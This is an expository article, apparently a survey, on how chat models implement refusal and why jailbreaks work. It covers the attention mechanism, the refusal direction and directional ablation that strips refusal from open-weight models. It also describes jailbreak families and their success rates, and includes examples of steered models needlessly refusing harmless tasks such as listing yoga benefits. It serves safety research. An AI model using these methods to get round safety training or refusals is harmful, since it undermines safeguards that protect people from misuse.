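# Attention, the residual stream and refusal: how language models implement safety behaviour and why jailbreaks work

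## How a transformer carries a request to an answer

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. It takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers also train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and the models usually do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, have spent several years trying to find which components produce refusal and what a jailbreak changes in them. Their findings depend on the details of the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Chat models still use a modified form of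 it.

A safety-trained chat model refuses a request for instructions on making a bomb from household items, but answers the same request when a harmless word replaces "bomb". *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to study refusal in six open models. Since the two requests differ in a single word, that word must trigger the refusal, and its effect must reach the position where the model produces the first word of its reply.

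### One vector per token

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each of them, the token's embedding. The 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers. In large language models the count can run into the tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer then updates every vector in two steps, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write as follows:

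$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The attention term uses the vectors at all positions up to and including $i$. The MLP term (multilayer perceptron, the layer's feed-forward part) uses only the vector at position $i$. The equations omit normalisation and the encoding of word order, which don't affect the argument.

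Both steps add to the vector instead of overwriting it, so after the last layer the vector at each position equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP steps have contributed. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to every later layer unless some component cancels it by adding the opposite. They saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this.

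After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Attention as the only route between positions

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the 2017 design, whose outputs add up. One head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

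$$\mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Training sets the values in the head's four $W$ matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector that the head compares. The condition $j \le i$ comes from a mask that stops each position from using information from later positions.

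This formula does two separate jobs. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head attends to. They give each earlier token a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues show that the two jobs are independent with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights frozen. In their models, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so only the copying remains. These were toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and only the separation of the two jobs carries over safely to a chat model.

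The weights sum to one, and this has a consequence for safety, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Suppose we then add a fourth token, D, with a score of 3.

| Token | Score | Weight with three tokens | Weight with four tokens |
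|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.087 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| D | 3 | – | 0.644 |

Token A has the same score and content as before, but the head now copies only about a third as much from it. If A is the word "bomb", the head passes on correspondingly less information about the bomb. Adding many low-scoring tokens can have the same effect. Replacing D with a hundred tokens that each score 0 would cut A's weight to 0.067. Adversarial suffixes are strings that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a request. They appear to work partly by drawing attention away from the request.

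The MLP cannot make up for such a loss. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues applies the MLP to each position separately and identically. Each MLP neuron computes one number from the vector at its position and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. As Chu and colleagues point out, a neuron therefore cannot identify which token in a request is harmful. It can only strengthen or transform a signal that has already arrived at its position.

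In the bomb request and its twin, the two runs are identical in all layers at every position before the differing word, because the mask blocks any influence from later tokens. At the differing word, the vectors differ from the start. At every later position, they start out identical and can diverge only when a head copies information from a position where they already differ. This may take several steps, with one head moving information from "bomb" to a later word and another head, some layers on, moving it from there to the end. If the final position leads to a refusal in one run and an answer in the other, attention has carried the difference there. This follows from the architecture alone, but identifying which heads do it requires experiments.

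### The chat template and the first word of the reply

Chat software wraps each request in a template before the model receives it: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues call everything in the template after the request the post-instruction tokens. These few tokens are the same for every request, and because they come after it, attention can reach all of it from their positions. Any difference in their residual stream between the bomb request and its twin must therefore have come from the requests through attention, which makes these tokens a convenient place to look for an emerging decision about whether to refuse.

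At the last of these tokens the model predicts the first token of its reply, and in the open models of 2023 and 2024 that token gave away a great deal. Arditi and colleagues found that each model family opened its refusals with very few stock phrases: "I cannot" for Gemma and Llama, "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Qwen. They could therefore estimate the chance of a refusal without generating any text, by adding up the probabilities $p_t$ of the tokens that begin such phrases, a set $R$, and taking the log-odds:

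$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The metric is 0 at even odds and about 2.2 when the probability is 0.9. It takes so little compute that researchers can compare hundreds of internal edits in one sitting. But it relies on stock phrases, so it would be unreliable for a model that varies its refusals or also begins helpful replies with "I".

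### Concepts as directions

A residual-stream vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and there is little reason to expect any single number to stand for a concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one, and the projection $\hat{r}\cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions, and a large projection means the concept is strongly present. Researchers have reported directions for truth, sentiment, humour and the language of a text, and Arditi and colleagues report one for refusal.

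Directions are especially useful because the residual stream is additive. The final vector is a sum, so its projection onto a direction is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each neuron. A researcher can use these terms to measure how much each component pushed the stream towards refusal. The terms cover only what each component writes directly, so they leave out any effect a head has by activating a later head.

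A direction's effect on a model doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they allow that it might represent something like harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name.

### Safety training and the main kinds of jailbreak

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add that habit in later stages of training, which *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) summarises. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training often follows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that human raters would prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The 13 open models that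 Arditi and colleagues examine include some with preference training (Llama and Gemma) and some with only supervised fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi).

Four families of jailbreak recur in the research on model internals. In an optimised attack, a search program, often guided by the model's gradients, finds an adversarial suffix that is usually gibberish to a human reader. Giarrusso and colleagues write that suffixes found on one model often work on others, but Arditi and colleagues call transfer from open models to closed ones unclear. Role-play and persuasion attacks use ordinary language to give the model a persona without rules, frame the request as fiction or appeal to authority. Translation and encoding attacks put the request in a form that safety training covered only lightly, such as a language with little training data. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which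 an assistant complies. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes, in its survey of earlier work, that their success grows with the number of examples.

Real attacks combine these techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Italian and English model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, of which 185 were successful attacks. Ready-made optimised triggers did best, with 12 successes in 51 conversations (23.5%). Impersonation and fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time, persuasion 14.4%, encoding and obfuscation 9.4%, and plain requests without any technique 6.4%. Attacks that dictated how the conversation or the reply should begin succeeded 31.1% of the time when combined with other techniques, which is consistent with the influence of opening words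 on what follows. The order of these families may not hold elsewhere, because the study tested only one small model, some tasks only asked for a hidden word or a piece of the system prompt, and the optimised triggers had few trials.

Tests of translated jailbreaks need particular care, because a model that cannot follow a request will not answer it harmfully and so can score as safe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in several Indian languages, found that models were more open to attack in English and Hindi than in languages in which they were less fluent. It attributes many of the low rates to weak command of the language.

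### Scoring refusal and attack success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack or internal edit. Most tests take their requests from three collections. AdvBench, from 2023, is the oldest. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, from malware to fraud. The third comes from *HarmBench* (2024), and Arditi and colleagues used 159 of its requests, in six categories. These samples are small, so a gap of a few percentage points between two attacks means little. With 100 requests and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 5 points.

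Deciding what counts as a harmful answer is harder. The oldest method, which also takes the least computation, searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as a success. *HarmBench* reports that AdvBench first used this method. Arditi and colleagues used a list of 12 phrases and published examples of its errors, all from models in which they had disabled refusal. Two harmless replies contained no stock phrase and so counted as successes. In one, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round. In the other, a model asked for a bomb tutorial gave a recipe based on baking soda and Epsom salt. A third reply opened with the standard AI language model apology but then outlined a laboratory break-in, and the list scored it as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from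 Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

Researchers still use phrase matching to detect refusals because it is free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure on about 215,000 replies, with a language model as a second judge, and notes that the list can miss implicit refusals. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that string matching agreed poorly with human judgement and that most other scorers were also inaccurate, generally overstating success. In its tests, jailbroken replies were often unhelpful, padded with material unrelated to the request.

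Better scorers judge a reply on more than one criterion. With the StrongREJECT rubric, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge model marks whether the reply refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5. This still favours higher scores, because the rubric instructs the judge to give the higher mark when in doubt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scorers with human labels and found large differences between them, even when they used the same judge model. Scorers that split the judgement into parts agreed more closely with the human labels, and HarmBench's purpose-trained classifier also did well. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same scorer.

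### What reading, adding, removing and patching can show

Studies of refusal use four methods to examine or change a model's internals, and each supports a different claim. The least invasive is reading, in which researchers record activations on harmful and harmless requests and check whether some direction separates them. If one does, the signal is present, but later layers may not use it. The signal may also reflect something other than harm, because test sets of harmful requests also differ from everyday instructions in topic and tone. Pairs that differ in one word, like the bomb request and its harmless counterpart, remove much of that doubt.

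To test whether a direction can cause refusal, researchers add it to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether the model then refuses harmless requests. But a large enough vector pushes the stream into a state that no real prompt would produce, and the model's behaviour in that state is weak evidence of how refusals normally arise.

To test whether refusal depends on a signal, researchers remove it. For a direction, they use directional ablation, which subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. For a head or neuron, they set the output to zero. If refusals stop, the removed signal was needed, provided that the edit did not damage the model more generally. To check for such damage, Chu and colleagues also remove the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons and average the results over ten draws. If refusals continue, the removed signal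 may still contribute to refusal, because several heads can do the same job, as Elhage and colleagues warn, and one may compensate for the loss of another.

Activation patching can trace a signal's route through the model, which may remain unknown even when the signal is both sufficient and necessary. Researchers run the bomb request and save the activations, then run its harmless twin and paste in the saved activation at one layer and one position. If the model now refuses the harmless request, that spot carried what separates the two. Repeating this over layers and positions traces the path from the word "bomb" to the final token. The pasted vector includes everything that differs between the runs at that spot, so the method is only as precise as the pair of prompts. Attention knockout tests a single link in the path by blocking attention from one group of tokens to another, for example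 from the post-instruction tokens to the request. If the model still refuses, the signal took another route.

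## Removing and adding one direction in the residual stream

Arditi and colleagues first used activation patching and related methods to look for the attention heads and neurons behind refusal. This gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 post that previewed their paper. They then tested a simpler idea, that many different harmful requests produce one common signal in the residual stream and the model refuses whenever that signal is strong. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and adding it to a harmless request should cause one. They found a direction with both effects in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

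### Steering before 2024

Researchers already knew how to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran the chat model Vicuna-13B on 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions and extracted a direction that separated new harmful instructions from new benign ones with over 90% accuracy. Adding the direction made the model more cautious. It refused 81% of harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, up from 16%, and followed 86% of benign requests, down from 94%. They reported no results on using this direction to switch refusal off.

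Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried to both increase and decrease refusal. They built their vector from multiple-choice questions, each shown once with the letter of the refusing answer at the end and once with the letter of the complying answer, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter. On new multiple-choice questions, adding the vector raised the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned to the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

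The effect vanished in free-form replies. GPT-4 rated how much refusal the 7-billion-parameter model showed on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average stayed at 4.6 whether Panickssery and colleagues added the vector, subtracted it or did neither. The same technique did change free-form replies for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), raising the rating for that trait from 2.8 to 4.7. The refusal vector came from answer letters rather than requests, and the researchers added it only after the user's prompt, so the model processed the request as usual. Either choice might explain the failure.

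### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues took their vector from the requests. They collected 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence or describing the benefits of college. They ran each model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$. The difference-in-means vector is the average over the harmful set minus the average over the harmless set:

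$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging the activations within each set smooths out variation between requests, and subtracting one average from the other cancels what the two sets share, such as the template tokens. The resulting direction captures every way the sets differ on average, including topic and tone as well as harmfulness.

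This procedure gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which makes 160 candidates. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and the refusal metric, the log-odds that the reply opens with a stock refusal. They picked the candidate whose removal lowered the metric most on harmful prompts. Adding it also had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last layers, where a direction might only represent the word "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from producing its usual opening without changing whatever led it to refuse.

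In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last token before the reply. The layer it came from ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

Two edits use the chosen vector. Activation addition adds it to the residual stream at the layer where it was found, at every token position:

$$x^{(l)} \leftarrow x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

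Directional ablation first scales the vector to length one, giving $\hat{r}$, and then subtracts from each activation its component along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and every token position. Each layer adds to the stream, so if they removed the direction at only one layer, later layers could add it back.

### A worked example in two dimensions

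Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, which averaged (4, 3) on harmful requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).

A harmful request with the activation (5, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along the direction. Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), which leaves (2.24, −1.68). The new component is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. Activation addition increases the component instead, and would move a harmless request from (1, −1) to (4, 3), the harmful average.

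One could also try to stop refusals by subtracting the full vector (3, 4) from every activation. The table compares this with ablation.

| | Activation | Component along the direction | After ablation | After subtracting (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84) | (1, −1) |
| Harmless average | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | (−2, −5) |
| One harmful request | (5, 2) | 4.6 | (2.24, −1.68) | (2, −2) |

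Ablation makes the two averages coincide, because they differed only along the removed direction, and it hardly moves the harmless average. Subtraction moves the harmful average to where harmless requests normally lie, but it also moves the harmless average to (−2, −5), far from the normal position of either kind of request.

Arditi and colleagues saw the same contrast in real models. In Llama-3 8B, ablation and subtraction stopped refusals equally well, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error much more. On the model's own replies to harmless instructions, the error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

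### What the two edits did to refusals

The main test of removal used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The 13 models refused nearly all of them when unedited. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and wrote harmful replies. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 1% and 15% differ because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be harmless.

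After the edit, Llama-3 8B could still write a refusal when asked to. Arditi and colleagues asked it to repeat the sentence with which it had refused a request for bomb instructions before the edit, and it did so word for word. This suggests that the edit does more than stop the model from producing its stock phrases.

For the reverse test, they added the vector while running the models on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous and its poses could strain the body. It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, calling that illegal and unethical. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes this half of the result as unsurprising, given what Zou and colleagues had already shown. The new finding was that removing one direction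 could switch off refusal in free-form replies.

Removing the direction worked less evenly on HarmBench, whose rules require each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). Arditi and colleagues tested the models with and without that prompt. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on 159 requests.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
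|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt makes little difference to the Qwen models and a very large one to Llama-2. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, so the wording of its default prompt is probably not the whole explanation. That prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, success rates fell only to 75.5% (7B) and 78.0% (14B). They also tried 12 system prompts on the two 7B models. Success averaged 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points) and 30.0% for Llama-2 (23.3 points). They leave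 open why Llama-2 is more sensitive.

This matters for the claim that refusal depends on the direction. The paper's chat templates for Llama-2 contain no system prompt, so the direction presumably reflects how the model refuses without one. With the direction removed from every layer, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without the system prompt and 4.4% with it. HarmBench counts harmful answers, not refusals, so a few of the other responses may have been poor attempts to comply, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. More likely, a system prompt gives Llama-2 a way to refuse that doesn't depend on this direction.

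Anyone who holds a model's weights can make the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method did not substantially change the risks of releasing open weights, because fine-tuning could already undo safety training. They also concluded that current safeguards cannot prevent misuse of open models. In a later review appended to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a supervisor of the project admits underestimating the demand. By then the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted about 5,000 models whose names advertised an adaptation of the technique. The supervisor still thinks that jailbroken open models would have been available without this work.

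### Effects on general ability

An edit that damaged the whole model could also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on standard benchmarks. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Most of the differences across the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception. Its score fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and by 2 points on MMLU. Yi 34B also had small but statistically significant losses.

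These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and they were run here without the chat template, so their results are weak evidence of how the model converses. The only check of conversation was an informal comparison, in which the edited Llama-3 8B answered a sample of harmless requests almost exactly as before, often word for word.

Scores fell in every model on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. They dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family and by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B. Many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model conceded that there was no definitive proof but offered reasons why governments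 might hide the truth. Correcting a questioner is a mild way of declining a request, so the edit, though narrow, apparently weakens more than outright refusals.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for later or larger ones. Later studies have mostly recovered a working direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted one from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing BeaverTails prompts that the model refused with ones that it answered, rather than comparing harmful and harmless prompts. As a check, the study added the direction on questions that the model had answered, which increased refusals, and removed it on questions that the model had refused, which reduced them.

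*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotional language causes needless refusals, used random directions as a control. Pushing activations along its refusal direction increased refusals and pushing them the opposite way reduced refusals, both by more than random directions did. This makes it less likely that any push of that size would have had the same effect.

Other languages offer a harder test, because the original prompts were in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a direction from English prompts and removed it while models answered harmful requests in other languages, then repeated the test with directions from three other languages. The directions transferred almost perfectly. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that the only truly low-resource language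 in that test was Yoruba, where transfer was limited. She repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added. Directions worked broadly in other languages when they came from a language in which the model has at least partly learned to refuse, but those from languages in which it has hardly learned to refuse did not work reliably anywhere. We would expect this if the method can only find a refusal signal where the model already produces one.

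Removing the direction works less well on some newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open models. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept from 1 point less to 37 points more refusal than the older one, depending on the pair and the method.

The clearest failure came from adding a direction during a prefill jailbreak, in which an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for refusal and added it during a strong version of this attack, at two different layers and several strengths, but this restored no refusals. The direction also predicted refusal poorly, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was nearly perpendicular to the study's separate direction for harm, whereas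 the original contrast of harmful with harmless prompts mixes harm and refusal. The two studies may therefore have tested different things under the same name. Even so, a vector that causes refusal on an ordinary request does not necessarily restore it during an attack.

### Necessary, sufficient and unexplained

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They chose it for having those properties. They started with a hundred or more candidates per model and kept only those that passed both tests, so success on the selection prompts follows automatically. But the requests in the main tests did not overlap with the selection prompts, so the direction must capture something general. The selection rule also doesn't explain why the two properties go together, because for *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* they had selected on removal alone,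 and the chosen direction still caused refusals when they added it.

Adding the direction induces refusal more strongly in some models than in others. In Llama-3 8B, it raised the average refusal metric on the harmless selection prompts to 7.7, which means near-certain refusal. The metric reached 1.1 in Qwen 7B, a refusal probability of about 75%, and 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, about 53% and barely over the threshold. A direction that is sufficient to induce refusal also need not be the only one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues (2026) steered a single Gemma model along 11 different refusal directions.

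Even a direction that passes both tests perfectly might not represent refusal. It could represent "this request is harmful" instead. If refusal normally follows from that judgement, removing the direction would stop refusals and adding it would cause them. Similarly, a smoke alarm can be silenced by covering the sensor or cutting the wire to the siren, and set off by blowing smoke at the sensor or powering the wire, so the two tests give the same results for the sensor and the wire. The yoga reply, which mentions danger, fits the harmfulness interpretation at least as well as it fits a bare impulse to refuse.

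The effect of adding a vector reveals little about what the vector represents. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to Llama-2 13B, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, but nobody would conclude from this that the direction represents compliance.

Some of the direction may also reflect the topics of the prompts used to find it. Young cites work by Petrov in which harmless prompts matched by topic to the harmful ones yielded no direction that controlled refusal. If others confirm that, the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts works partly because the prompts differ in ways other than harm. But closely matched prompts could cancel part of the real signal, since a model may treat a whole subject as risky.

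Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists" than a study of how best to extract it, and they say the direction's meaning remains unclear. In one of their smaller experiments, they showed the edited Llama-3 8B five requests and asked which it should reject. It named the same three as the unedited model, including a request for instructions for a Molotov cocktail, though the reasons it gave made little sense. A single exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that some information about which requests are off limits remains in the model after the direction is removed.

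The other experiment compared four chat models with their base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured how closely the base model's activations aligned with it. Alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The signal therefore exists before safety training, and they infer that safety training repurposes it rather than creating it.

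## Whether refusal is one direction or many

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction is enough to switch refusal off and on. Their experiment left open whether other directions would do the same, and whether a model declines a request for bomb-making instructions and an unanswerable question through the same mechanism. They also made a smaller assumption, that an activation with zero component along the direction contains no refusal signal.

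### The neutral point

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, directional ablation set the component along the refusal direction to 0, while harmless requests averaged −0.2 and harmful ones 4.8. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no special status. Typical activations often lie far from the zero vector, and a network's usual level of a behaviour is seldom "none". They take the harmless average $\nu$ as the neutral point instead:

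$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r}\cdot \nu)\,\hat{r} + \alpha r$$

The subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term adds the average harmless request's component, and the last adds $\alpha$ times the difference-in-means vector $r$. Every activation ends up with the harmless average's component when $\alpha = 0$ and the harmful average's when $\alpha = 1$. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless component.

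| | Activation | After ablation | Affine edit, α = 0 | Affine edit, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (4, 3) | (1.12, −0.84) | (1, −1) | (4, 3) |
| Harmless average | (1, −1) | (1.12, −0.84) | (1, −1) | (4, 3) |
| One harmful request | (5, 2) | (2.24, −1.68) | (2.12, −1.84) | (5.12, 2.16) |

The correction is tiny here only because −0.2 is close to zero. If both averages lay 50 units further along the direction, at 49.8 and 54.8, the difference-in-means vector would still be (3, 4), but ablation would move a typical harmless request by 49.8, about ten times the gap between the two averages.

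Something like this may have happened in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a chat model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was too strong an edit in this model, unlike in Llama 2. The affine edit produced coherent text. They also tested how well they could control refusal in ten open models. In Llama 3 8B, $\alpha = 0$ made the model answer both a request for a botnet and one for career advice, and $\alpha = 1$ made it refuse both. Activation addition alone cannot do this, because its result depends on each request's starting activation.

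Control was still imperfect. Responses to harmful and harmless requests were nearly alike only when $\alpha$ went somewhat below 0 or above 1, and a more thorough method of erasing the concept didn't help. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that ablation may leave some of the information behind. Their account still uses a single direction, with the zero point moved.

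### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradients rather than averaged activations, adjusting a random vector until it had the effects that Arditi and colleagues had used to select their direction.

Ablating a single direction found this way suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and it did less damage. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark where scores had fallen most in Arditi and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 without the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 without the searched one. Across the models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the searched direction. Presumably the difference-in-means direction had captured something besides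 refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone. Given $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, the cone contains every mixture of them with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, and a two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular directions. The cone excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

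They drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but as the dimensions increased, removing a sampled direction more often produced few harmful answers. The effect weakened faster in small models. It weakened less in Qwen2.5 14B, whose residual-stream vectors have 5,120 numbers, than in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, whose vectors have 1,536. A wider stream may have room for more distinct directions.

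A sceptic could reply that a cone is one true direction plus a margin of error, since any vector near a working direction should partly work. This would easily explain the successes of addition, but would explain those of ablation only if a small cut in the signal is often enough to stop a refusal. If a single true direction ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, each $b_i$ would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with it (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Adding $b_i$ would push the stream 45% as far along the true direction, and adding a larger multiple of $b_i$ would make up the difference. Ablating $b_i$ would remove only $0.45^2$, or 20%, of the signal, and ablation cannot be scaled up in the same way.

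Some evidence also suggests that directions within a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues compared replies under several directions from a four-dimensional cone with repeated random replies under one direction, keeping the most harmful result for each request. With few tries, the varied directions did better, so one direction worked on some requests where another failed. With many tries, chance variation in the replies mattered more.

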